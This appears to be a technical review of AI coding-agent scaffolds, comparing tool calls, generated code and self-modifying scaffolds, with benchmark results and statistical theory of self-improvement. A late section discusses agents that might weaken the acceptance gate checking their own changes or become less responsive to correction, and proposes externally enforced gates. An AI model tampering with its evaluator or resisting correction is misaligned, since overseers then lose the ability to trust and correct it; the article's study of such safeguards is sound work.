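# Self-modifying scaffolds in AI coding agents, compared with fixed tool-calling

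## Tool calls, generated programs and agents that change their own scaffold

An AI coding agent is software that takes a request such as "fix this bug" and carries it out in a codebase by searching files, editing them, running the tests and reporting back. It has two parts. The language model, a neural network trained to continue text, only produces text. The scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call a "harness", is the ordinary software around the model. It supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow, and carries out the actions the model requests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the ways of improving an agent into updating the model's parameters and updating the scaffold, which is usually faster and easier to undo.

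People usually write the scaffold, and the agent works inside it. Newer designs let the model do some of this work by writing programs that call the tools, writing its plan as code, or rewriting the scaffold itself. The scaffold can greatly affect how many tasks a model solves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks inside an early scaffold and 28.3% inside a later one. The scaffold also determines what people can check in advance, since they can read a fixed list of tools before the agent starts but not a tool it writes partway through the task.

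### The agent loop

The scaffold runs the model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from general instructions, tool definitions, a note on permissions and the working directory, and the user's request, then sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request, usually in the data format JSON, that names one predefined function and its arguments.

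In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model has no direct access to the disk, so it requests the tool `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The scaffold runs the command and appends the request and its output to the prompt as two items linked by a shared identifier. Then it sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

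Every tool result takes up room in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one query, so Codex replaces the conversation history with a shorter version once its length passes a threshold. Each new prompt normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation. Changing the tool list mid-conversation, for example by adding a tool, means the prompts no longer match, and the server has to repeat that computation.

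Codex's tools come from the scaffold, from OpenAI's servers and from the user. Users mostly add theirs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. A developer writes one MCP server, which publishes a list of tools with their descriptions and argument formats, and any agent that supports the standard can discover and call them. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes developers who routinely connect an agent to hundreds or thousands of tools. Codex's sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, covers only Codex's own shell tool, so MCP tools have to enforce their own limits.

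### Four designs, by what the agent may write

One small job can illustrate how the designs differ. Suppose 40 files in a codebase each contain the line `rows = db.get_rows(sql)`, and `get_rows` is deprecated. Its replacement, `iter_rows`, yields rows one at a time instead of returning a list. Two of the 40 callers later call `len(rows)`, which works on a list but fails on an iterator, so their tests break after the change. The scaffold starts with three tools: `find_callers(name)`, `replace(file, line, old, new)` and `run_tests()`, which returns each failure with its error message and the location of the call that caused it.

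A model turn here means one query to the model and its response. (Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's request and the final answer.) The counts below are calculated for a hypothetical example in which the model makes no other mistakes.

| Design | What people fix beforehand | What the model writes | When that can change | Does it outlive the task? | Model turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
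| Fixed tool calls | Tools and control flow | One request with its arguments | Every turn, within the given tools | No | 46 |
| Code actions | Tools and an interpreter | A short program | Every turn | Only if the agent saves the program | 3 |
| Executable plans | Tools and a runtime that expands the plan | A code skeleton, then the missing functions | When execution reaches a gap or fails | Normally no | 3 or 4 |
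| Self-modifying scaffold | The model, and usually the test for accepting changes | Tools, control flow or the scaffold's source code | During a task or between tasks | Usually yes | 5, then 2 for the next such job |

With fixed tool calls, every replacement costs a turn and looks like this:

```json
{"name": "replace",
 "arguments": {"file": "billing/report.py", "line": 88,
               "old": "get_rows", "new": "iter_rows"}}
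```

The model uses one turn for the search, 40 for edits and one for the tests. The two errors come back as text. The model then requests two more edits to wrap the calls in `list(...)`, runs the tests again and writes its closing message. A scaffold that accepts several requests in one response would need fewer turns, though the model would still write out all 42 edits. This is tedious, but each edit passes through the scaffold separately, so the scaffold can log it, refuse it or refer it to a person.

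"Fixed" means that the agent cannot alter the arrangement, though the arrangement can still vary. *SWE-MILE*, a 2026 paper on training coding agents, describes RepairAgent, a program-repair agent whose scaffold makes different tools available at different stages, following a finite-state machine. People wrote the state machine, and the agent cannot change it.

A code action replaces the single request with a short program:

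```python
for c in find_callers("get_rows"):
    replace(c.file, c.line, "get_rows", "iter_rows")
failures = run_tests()
print(failures)
```

This one turn makes 42 tool calls, and only the printed failures go back into the prompt. On the second turn, the model writes a loop over `failures` that adds `list(...)` and runs the tests again. On the third turn, it writes the closing message.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued for this format, which they named CodeAct, in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*. A program can loop, branch and pass one tool's output straight to another. It can also import existing software packages, so nobody has to wrap each one as a tool. Programming languages already produce error messages, which the model can use to correct its mistakes. Training data also contains far more code than examples of any particular JSON format. In their tests, most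 models did better with code on tasks that combined several tools, though this result needs to be examined alongside later comparisons.

Anthropic applies the idea to MCP by presenting each tool as a code file in a directory. The model opens only the definitions it needs, and its program can cut a 10,000-row spreadsheet down to five rows before the model sees any of it. Anthropic acknowledges that running model-written programs requires a secure environment with resource limits and monitoring. Another drawback is that a program can fail partway through. If the loop in the example crashes at the 23rd file, 22 files have already changed, and the model has to work out what state the files are in.

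An executable plan goes further by writing down the whole job as a program, including parts the model cannot yet fill in. The unfinished version is a code skeleton:

```python
def migrate():
    for c in find_callers("get_rows"):
        replace(c.file, c.line, "get_rows", "iter_rows")
    for f in run_tests():
        repair(f)
    assert run_tests() == []

def repair(f):
    raise NotImplementedError    # placeholder
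```

The model writes this on its first turn, before it knows whether any test will fail. The runtime makes the 40 replacements, runs the tests and reaches `repair` when one fails. It then prompts the model for the missing body, and the model writes one line that adds `list(...)`. If every test had passed, the model would not have written that body. The runtime reuses it for the second failure, and the model writes its closing message on the third turn. A runtime that requested a new body for every call to a placeholder would need a fourth turn.

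In rough outline, *ReCode* (2025) turns the task into a single root placeholder, which the model expands into code. It executes any primitive actions in that code and expands the remaining placeholders recursively, keeping all variables in one namespace throughout the task. When generated code crashes, ReCode queries the model again with the original placeholder and the traceback, the interpreter's record of the error.

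The earlier *AdaPlanner* (2023) has the model write a complete plan in Python, then revise it when the environment doesn't respond as expected. In a simulated household, for example, the first plan for cleaning a lettuce fails, and the revised plan sends the agent to a sink before it starts cleaning. In the example of the 40 callers, the model would rewrite its plan after the final `assert` failed.

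Skeletons are also used in plain code generation. In *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024), the model writes a function that calls other functions that do not exist yet, fills those in recursively, and then rewrites the parent function based on the finished ones. It chooses among several samples by consensus. The result is the program the user asked for, whereas ReCode's functions direct the agent's own actions and the user may never see them.

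In a self-modifying scaffold the agent changes its own equipment and keeps the change. Faced with the migration, it might write a new tool, find that two tests fail, and revise the tool:

```python
# saved tool, second version
def migrate(old, new):
    for c in find_callers(old):
        replace(c.file, c.line, old, new)
    for f in run_tests():
        if "has no len()" in f.error:     # added after the two failures
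            replace(f.file, f.line,
                    f"db.{new}(sql)", f"list(db.{new}(sql))")
    return run_tests()
```

The agent takes one turn to write the first version of the tool, a second to call it, a third to revise it and a fourth to call it again, followed by a closing message. For a single job, this takes more turns than a code action. Reusing the tool could make up for the extra turns on the next migration, which would take one call and a closing message.

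Whether it does depends on what the agent saved. The tool above has the argument name `sql` written into it, so its repair step would do nothing for callers that pass `path`. An acceptance gate, a check that a proposed change must pass before it takes effect, might catch this:

```python
candidate = scaffold.with_tool(migrate)
if score(candidate, other_tasks) >= score(scaffold, other_tasks):
    scaffold = candidate
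```

A gate that only replayed the same 40 callers would miss the flaw. The gate also adds work, because it runs the agent on further tasks, and the five turns do not include that work. Agents of this kind also differ in when they modify themselves. Live-SWE-agent writes tools while it works on an issue, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own source code between rounds of tasks.

### Why the boundary is blurred

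These designs look further apart on paper than they are in use. Codex is a fixed tool-calling agent by any ordinary description, yet one of its tools is a shell, and a shell command can be a program:

```json
{"name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "grep -rl 'db.get_rows(' src | xargs sed -i 's/db.get_rows(/db.iter_rows(/'; pytest"}}
```

This is strictly one tool call, but it changes all 40 files and runs the tests, and the whole job would take three turns, as with code actions. The 46 turns in the table are therefore for a scaffold with narrow tools and no shell. Willison (2025) reports in *Code execution with MCP* that he stopped using MCP with coding agents altogether because command-line programs and code libraries do the same work better.

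The boundary between generating programs and changing the scaffold is just as unclear. An agent with a shell can save a script to disk and run it again later. Anthropic describes agents that store working code as reusable functions and build up their own toolbox over time. If the scaffold loads the directory of saved functions at the start of each task, an agent that can write files there can change the scaffold, even if the designers didn't intend it. Adding tools this way also avoids the caching penalty, because the official tool list stays the same.

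A better test than the format of a request is to ask what changed and whether the agent used the change again. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey from August 2026, make this precise. They write the agent at round *t* as

A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t)

where S stands for assets (memory, skills, tools and context), H for architecture (harness, workflow and the organisation of several agents) and θ for the model's parameters. Running the agent on a task yields the software it produced, a record of its actions and some feedback. An update mechanism may use the record and the feedback to propose a new agent, A′. If the proposal passes, A_{t+1} = A′; if not, A_{t+1} = A_t. The 40 edited files belong to the software produced. The saved `migrate` tool belongs to S, and a new rule that the agent must run the tests after every tenth edit would belong to H.

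For Zhou and colleagues a self-evolving coding agent has to meet four criteria:

1. The change affects an identifiable part of the agent. Repairing the two failing callers does not count, however clever the repair. Nor does AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, since what it improves is the algorithm.
2. The system itself generates the change from coding experience. A developer who reads the logs and adds a `migrate` tool by hand has improved the agent, but the agent has not evolved.
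3. The agent keeps the change and actually uses it later, in the same task or another. A tool that sits unused in a directory fails here.
4. Later work gets better, more reliable or cheaper as a result, in a comparison with the old agent under similar conditions.

The fourth criterion is demanding. Zhou and colleagues express it as an expected gain,

ΔJ = E[ s(A_{t+1}, q; B) − s(A_t, q; B) ]

where *s* is the score on a task *q*, *B* is an execution budget that both agents share, and the average runs over the kind of tasks for which the change is supposed to help. A passing test suite on the 40 callers tells us nothing about this quantity. One would have to give the old agent and the new agent the same fresh migrations, and the same budget, and compare. This also makes the survey's term narrower than "self-modifying scaffold", which covers a scaffold that rewrites itself and gets worse. On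 the other side it is broader, because it takes in agents that retrain their own model. Of the 108 methods in the survey, 51 mainly change assets, 43 change architecture and only 14 change the model. Two of the 108 date from 2023 and 75 from 2026.

### Three fixed designs and the benchmark behind them

Self-modifying scaffolds have to be judged against fixed ones, and three fixed scaffolds are the main points of comparison. They are known largely for their results on SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is an issue from the code-hosting site GitHub that developers have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it has to change the code to resolve the issue. Its patch must then pass hidden tests, including some that failed before the original fix and others that passed both before and after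 it. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) found that models struggled in a plain Linux shell, which offers no simple way to edit a few lines and no warning when an edit is broken. They therefore added a small set of specialised commands to the shell. The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. The search commands return at most 50 results and suggest a narrower query if there are more. The edit command runs a syntax checker and discards invalid edits. SWE-agent also shortens older outputs to a single line each. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 18.0% of SWE-bench Lite, against 11.0% for the same model with only a shell.

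When Yang and colleagues swapped in a search tool that showed results one by one, as a human's editor would, the score dropped to 12.0%, below the 15.7% with no search tool. The model tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget. This is a good reason to suspect that tools an agent makes for itself can also lower its score.

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead had the scaffold choose each step. They argued that agents misuse complicated tools, get lost over 30 or 40 turns, and let one wrong step affect later ones. The Agentless scaffold asks the model a fixed series of questions. The model names suspicious files from a tree of the repository, and a similarity search adds others. The model then narrows these to classes and functions, and then to places to edit. It drafts several patches and writes tests that should reproduce the bug. The scaffold runs those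 tests with the project's existing ones, ranks the patches and submits the best.

Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per issue, the best result among open-source systems at the time. It would probably suit the 40 callers badly, because the pipeline narrows a problem down to a few locations and has no step where the model sees two failing tests and tries again. Model developers still found it useful well after 2024 because it reduces a long job to a few gradable steps. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) adopts it with a shortened search stage so that training can concentrate on writing the patch.

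Xia and colleagues also examined the tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that 4.3% of the issues contained the exact fix and 10.0% lacked information needed to solve the task. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators then had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. They dropped a task if any of its three reviewers found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. The annotators judged that 196 of these would take a developer less than 15 minutes and that only 45 would take more than an hour.

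The third design, mini-SWE-agent, comes from the team behind SWE-agent. It drops nearly all of SWE-agent's distinctive features and gives the model only a bash shell. It runs each command as a separate process and adds each output to the end of the history. In their description of *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the developers report a core of about 100 lines of Python and a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. They say models have become capable enough to do without the special tools. That is plausible, but the score alone is not enough evidence, because both the models and the task set changed between 2024 and the later runs.

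SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent as the common setup for comparing models. The first version extracted commands from the model's text, while the second has the model send them as tool calls. The maintainers warn that scores from the two versions may not be comparable. A bash-only agent can therefore switch between the "code" and "tool calls" categories without any change in what it can do.

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good measure of the best models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the description had serious flaws, such as a test that requires a function name the issue never mentions. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting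 the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Memorization distorts comparisons between two scaffolds less when both use the same model, since the model has seen the same answers in both arms. The broken tests still make a better scaffold's advantage harder to detect.

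## What theory says about programs that change themselves

Recent papers write an agent as a pair, A = (θ, Σ), where θ is again the model's parameters and Σ is the whole scaffold, which Zhou and colleagues split into assets and architecture. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, describe self-improvement as a repeated update, which in slightly simplified notation is

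A_{t+1} = IMPROVE(A_0, …, A_t; F_t)

Here F_t is the feedback available at round *t*, such as test results, criticism or records of earlier runs. When an agent modifies only its scaffold, θ stays fixed and A_t = (θ, Σ_t), so every gain has to come from using the same model better.

### What source code can express

The usual argument for letting an agent edit its own source code is that code can represent everything else an agent might change. An agent that can rewrite only its prompts cannot give itself a new tool or change the order of its steps. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, point out that most programming languages are Turing-complete, so they can express any computation given enough time and memory. A search through programs could therefore reach any prompt, tool set or workflow. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, say that source code edits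 can make every change that text edits can, and others besides. They add that code takes effect every time, whereas a prompt works only if the model follows it.

In symbols, let J(θ, Σ) be the agent's expected score, P the set of scaffolds that prompt edits can reach and C the larger set that code edits can reach. Since C contains P,

max J(θ, Σ) over C ≥ max J(θ, Σ) over P

This is correct but weak, because it compares the best scaffold in each set without showing how to find either. If a good scaffold depends on 20 yes-or-no design choices, there are about a million possible scaffolds, and running each on 60 tasks would take about 63 million runs. Hu and colleagues treat the search space and the search algorithm as separate parts of the problem. They also give their model a small framework to start from, since programming everything from scratch would be inefficient.

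In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define reachability as the probability that one attempt by the agent produces a change that improves results on previously failed tasks by at least a set amount and disturbs other tasks by no more than a set amount. If reachability is *r*, then *N* independent attempts include at least one such change with probability 1 − (1 − r)^N. If *r* is 2%, 20 attempts give a 33% chance. Allowing more kinds of edit raises *r* only if the model also makes better proposals.

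The fixed model also sets a limit. Sengupta (2026) observes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that an acceptance gate can only select among behaviours that model already produces. On 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Sengupta found that the choice of model mattered most. The machinery around it added four solved tasks with one strong model and five with another.

A self-modifying agent is also no more expressive than an ordinary agent with a shell. If the ordinary agent can call a language model from the shell, it can write a second agent with any scaffold and hand over the task. Even a prompt is enough in theory. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that a single fixed Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can compute any computable function given the right prompt. They constructed this Transformer for the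 proof, and it needs exact arithmetic and as many intermediate steps as the computation takes. A trained model with a finite context window has neither, but real computers also lack the unlimited memory that makes Python Turing-complete.

An agent with a shell can compute anything computable, but by default the scaffold determines how much of each result goes back into the prompt. The practical difference is that editing Σ lets the agent control this amount. Turing completeness doesn't show how much that control helps, so experiments have to measure it.

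### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment and the utility function, which is the quantity to maximise. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs, and the machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that

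u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

If the machine keeps searching, it may find a better rewrite later. The inequality accounts for that chance, so proving it shows that switching now is better than waiting for any of the alternatives. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, although this is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. The machine may also rewrite the proof searcher under the same condition.

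Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must reject any improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, and with limited time it also misses improvements whose proofs take too long.

A coding agent faces an earlier obstacle, because nobody has the axioms needed to prove that a new search tool helps. Those axioms would have to determine how a model with billions of parameters reacts to the tool. Schmidhuber's axioms can include probabilities, so randomness alone does not rule out a proof. Intuition is a poor substitute. The search tool that Yang and colleagues tried in SWE-agent looked sensible but lowered the score. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore gave up proof and tested each new version of their agent on coding tasks, usually up to 60, with 200 for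 the most promising versions.

### What it costs to test instead of prove

A score on 60 tasks is noisy. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 60) ≈ 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points. Now suppose the agent produces 20 variants of itself, all exactly as good as the original, and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 12 points above its true rate. The log would show a rise from 50% to 62%, although none of the changes did anything.

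Adding tasks reduces the lead due to luck only slowly. Using all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would still leave a lead of about 4 points due to luck, and reducing it to 2 points would take about 2,200 tasks. Testing *M* variants on *N* tasks takes *MN* runs, as Ren and colleagues note, so testing 20 variants on 500 tasks takes 10,000 runs.

The 12 points are a high estimate, because real tasks differ in difficulty and all the variants face the same ones. Suppose every variant solves 20 of the 60 tasks, none solves another 20, and the remaining 20 are coin flips. The scores then vary by only 3.7 points, and the lucky lead falls to about 7. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, make this exact by separating the error that all variants share from the error peculiar to each. If the true effects of the changes have variance s² and the individual errors have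 variance e², the best of *K* variants overstates its gain on average by

κ_K × e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ_K is the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. With s = 0 and e = 6.5 points, this gives the 12 points above. If the variants truly differ by as much as the noise, the overstatement falls to about 8.5 points, because the winner then owes part of its lead to merit.

Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions and solving arithmetic problems. They did not test coding agents. When they reused the same 16 test items in every round, the final score exceeded accuracy on unseen items by 13 to 20 points; with 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Retesting the starting and final versions on fresh tasks removes this bias, since luck on the old tasks does not carry over, but the noise remains. In these experiments, a check on 64 fresh items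 reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which was still as large as a typical gain.

### A certificate in place of a proof

An agent that keeps modifying itself gives luck many chances. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace Schmidhuber's proof with a statistical certificate and limit the risk of error over the agent's whole lifetime. The agent can look for candidates in any way it likes. The system then freezes one candidate and compares it with the current version on newly sampled tasks. Before seeing the results, it sets aside an error allowance α_k for the *k*-th comparison, and all the allowances together may not exceed a budget δ. One suitable schedule is

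α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the allowance α_k is 2.5% for the first comparison, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The chance of accepting a useless or harmful change in comparison *k* is at most α_k, so the chance of ever accepting one is at most the sum of the allowances, which is δ.

This holds only if the sampling is valid for each frozen candidate, the score continues to measure the same thing, and the agent cannot alter the evaluator or the budget record. The system may draw repeatedly from a fixed pool of tasks, but the certificate then covers only performance on that pool. The certificate also does not guarantee progress, since an agent can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting every change.

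For one simple test, Wu and colleagues calculate how many paired comparisons are enough to accept a true gain of size μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

To have an 80% chance of accepting a change that gains 5 points, a system needs about 8,100 comparisons on its first attempt and 14,600 on its twentieth. More powerful statistical tests need fewer, but even a tenth as many would exceed the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

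In a revised version of the paper, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a numerical integration program that adjusts its own settings. At the looser of two accuracy targets, a rule that accepted any change that did better on eight sampled tasks let in a useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. With certificates this never happened, and the final success rate was 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but the method needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change, with no lifetime budget, did just as well with fewer evaluations. In four simulated settings, the lifetime budget led to a worse final result than the ordinary test.

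Hu and Tang likewise found that strict acceptance rules did not improve results over whole runs. On one classification task, a standard significance test ended 7 points behind the rule of keeping whatever scored higher with one model, and 12 points behind with another. Strict rules probably make most sense where a bad change does lasting harm, since elsewhere they mainly discard improvements.

A cautious gate can also bring improvement to a halt. The basic rule that Cai and colleagues propose permits an average change of *d* on tasks the agent already solved, and treats all of it as a possible loss. If the agent fails a share *Z* of its tasks, the rule can approve nothing once the expected score reaches

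1 − (1 − Z)d − measurement error

With pass-or-fail tasks, d = 5 points and a measurement error of 4 points, the agent stops improving at about 91%, even if better scaffolds exist. Cai and colleagues also describe a gate that can approve changes beyond this ceiling by estimating each candidate's actual losses.

### When a better score weakens learning

Certificates guard against accepting changes that scored well by luck, but an agent can also keep adding to itself until it overfits its tests. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension", in which a change can raise the score by which the agent judges itself while weakening the conditions for learning that generalizes to new cases.

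In one example, a learner sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score. A polynomial of degree 59 can reproduce any labels on 60 distinct points, even random ones, so a perfect score on those points is no reason to expect it to classify the next point correctly. A coding agent could do something similar by adding a template for every test task it fails.

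The VC dimension measures this kind of flexibility as the largest number of examples on which a family of predictors can produce every possible labelling. For the polynomials it equals the degree plus one. Wang and colleagues prove that learning is possible for every distribution of data if and only if the family of all predictors an agent could reach under its own modification rule has a finite VC dimension. "Learning" here means that, given enough examples, the result is very likely to be almost as good as the best predictor in the family. Hu, Lu and Clune count the freedom to become any program as an advantage of code, but that freedom removes this guarantee.

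Wang and colleagues propose two gates that every change must pass. The change must reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε bounds the measurement error and τ is a safety margin. The new version must also belong to a family with a VC dimension of at most *K*, which people choose before looking at the validation data. Each accepted change then very probably lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many changes the agent can accept. For example, if the error starts at 50%, the best achievable error is 20% and τ is 2 points, the agent can accept at most 15 changes.

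The difficulty is the size of ε, which is roughly proportional to √((K + ln(1/p)) / n) for *n* validation tasks and a failure probability *p*. If we ignore the constant factor, ε is 0.47 when K = 10, n = 60 and p = 5%, so the gate would require an improvement of more than 90 points. With 10,000 tasks it would still require about 7 points. Nobody knows a useful value of *K* for a scaffold around a language model. Limiting the source code to 10 kilobytes bounds *K* for a deterministic agent, but only at about 80,000, one for each bit.

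Other assumptions fit coding agents loosely. The main theorems concern supervised learning from independent examples drawn from a fixed distribution, and they mostly treat one component of the learner at a time. In a real codebase, issues depend on earlier changes, and one scaffold edit can alter memory, tools and workflow together. The guarantee also covers every distribution, so an agent that loses it may still do well on the tasks people give it. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a rising score on a small, reused test set, but it does not imply that self-modifying agents will get worse.

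Both 2025 papers assume that the agent cannot tamper with the gate. Wang and colleagues write that an agent optimising its score may face pressure to weaken the gate, and that a second gate protecting the first would itself need protection. They do not solve this regress, but suggest making the gate unchangeable or enforcing it from outside. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a similar implementation, in which the agent cannot alter the execution interface, the sandboxes or the check on what it may edit. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) raises a similar problem for safety training, which loses its effect if an agent's changes make it less responsive to later correction.

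### Why no checker can vet every program

People could also try to analyse a generated program before it runs. Rice's theorem limits how far this can go. Take any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Consider this tool:

```python
def tool(folder):
    mystery()             # deletes nothing, but may never finish
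    delete_all(folder)
```

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a tool will delete anything. Here the answer depends on whether `mystery` finishes, so the checker would have to solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

People can still prove facts about particular programs. A checker can also return "unknown" in hard cases, and the scaffold can refuse to run those programs, though this means refusing some harmless ones. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns functions with infinite domains, whereas a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. For example, if a deterministic program is limited to ten minutes on one known codebase, running it on a copy of that codebase shows what it does there.

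Fixed tool calls avoid the problem because they can express very little. A `replace` request names a file, and the scaffold only has to check whether the agent may edit that file. A restricted language can allow somewhat more. If programs can loop only over finite lists and call only approved tools that always return, every program finishes, and the scaffold can list in advance which tools a program might call. The loop over 40 callers could be written in such a language. A general shell tool removes these guarantees because its argument can be any program.

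A sandbox can block a program's attempt to write outside the project folder when it happens, so there is no need to predict whether the program will try. Similarly, a time limit stops programs that would otherwise never finish. Zhang and colleagues run their agents under both. Even with these controls, a script can still ruin every file it has permission to edit.

### How one mistake spreads

The amount of damage depends on whether the agent makes its edits one at a time or with a single script. If each step has a 99% chance of succeeding and steps fail independently, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is 0.99^20, or about 82%. For the 40 edits in the earlier migration example, it is about 67%. The agent could instead write one script with a 99% chance of being correct, but a bug in that script would damage all 40 files at once.

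| | 40 separate edits | One script |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that every file is right | 67% | 99% |
| Average number of damaged files | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of damaging ten or more files | Less than one in a billion | 1% |

The average damage is the same, but the script's failures are rarer and larger. They can be easier to notice because many tests fail together, while one wrong edit among 40 may go unnoticed.

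The comparison makes both designs look better than they are. A script with loops and string matching is harder to write correctly than a single replacement. If the script's reliability fell to 67%, it would leave every file intact no more often than the separate edits do, and it would damage 13 files on average. Separate edits also do not fail independently. A model that is wrong about how `iter_rows` works will probably repeat the mistake at every caller, though it has 40 chances to detect it.

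A self-modifying scaffold can carry a bug into later tasks. The saved `migrate` tool, which assumed that every caller used the argument name `sql`, would skip the same repairs in each new migration until a test or a person caught the flaw. A bug in the agent's editing tool is worse, because the agent needs that tool to fix it. Zhang and colleagues therefore discard any new version of their agent that can no longer edit code.

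## Controlled comparisons of tool calls and generated code

Researchers can measure the effect of generated code by giving a model the same tasks twice and changing only whether it acts through tool calls or code. In these experiments, code usually uses fewer tokens, but its effect on the number of tasks solved varies much more, from large gains to large losses.

### What code adds to a tool call

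In 2024 Wang and colleagues separately tested two of the advantages they expected from CodeAct: models' familiarity with code and the ability to combine several tools in one action.

To test the effect of familiarity without the advantage of combining calls, Wang and colleagues asked 17 models for a single tool call, written as Python, as JSON or as text in a fixed format. Most models did about as well or better in Python. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 was an exception, with 82.7% of its calls correct in JSON and 76.7% in Python. Wang and colleagues suspect that commercial developers had trained their models specifically on JSON calls.

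Another test measured the benefit of combining tools on 82 tasks that typically need several, such as planning a trip. The same version of GPT-4 solved 74.4% of these with code and 52.4% with JSON, and code took about two fewer turns. JSON had been the easier format for this model, so the advantage presumably came from combining tools. Code was best or joint best for 12 of the 17 models, but it did little for weak ones. No open-weight model solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, and Claude Instant dropped from 31.7% with JSON to 20.7% with code. The ten-turn limit on each task also favours a format that does more per turn, so a higher limit might have narrowed the gap.

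*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The comparison used 309 items from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. Each item has a request, descriptions of the available functions, and the calls a correct answer must contain. In one condition, the model requested the functions in JSON. In the other, it wrote a Python script that imported them, and the scaffold ran the script once.

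Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%, GPT-5.6 Terra gained the same amount, and the five Anthropic models gained between 0 and 6.5 points. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 to 5 points, so many of the smaller gains could be noise. The other three did far worse with code. GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. Code averaged 77.0% across all 14 models, against 78.6% for tool calls, but without these three it averaged 82.3% against 78.0%.

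All three models wrote the two characters `\n`, a common code for a line break, where the script needed an actual new line, so Python rejected their longer scripts. The error most affected requests that need several independent function calls, since those usually take several lines. In the two main categories of these requests, code scored 14.1 points lower than JSON on average across all the models. The gap is smaller when the three failing models are excluded.

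Code did better than JSON when requests needed many more calls. Patel and colleagues tested 32 further items that needed between 7 and 48 calls, and 13 of the 14 models did at least as well with code as with JSON. GPT-5 improved from 71.9% with JSON to 96.9% with code. Claude Sonnet 5 made every required JSON call when there were 70 or fewer but never made all 100 when 100 were required, though its scripts did. GPT-5.6 Sol could make 100 calls in JSON, so the limit is not inherent in the format. Code used more tokens for small numbers of calls because the instructions for writing scripts lengthen the prompt. The two formats used equal numbers of tokens at about 26 calls, and at 48 calls code used 3,535 tokens while JSON used 5,097.

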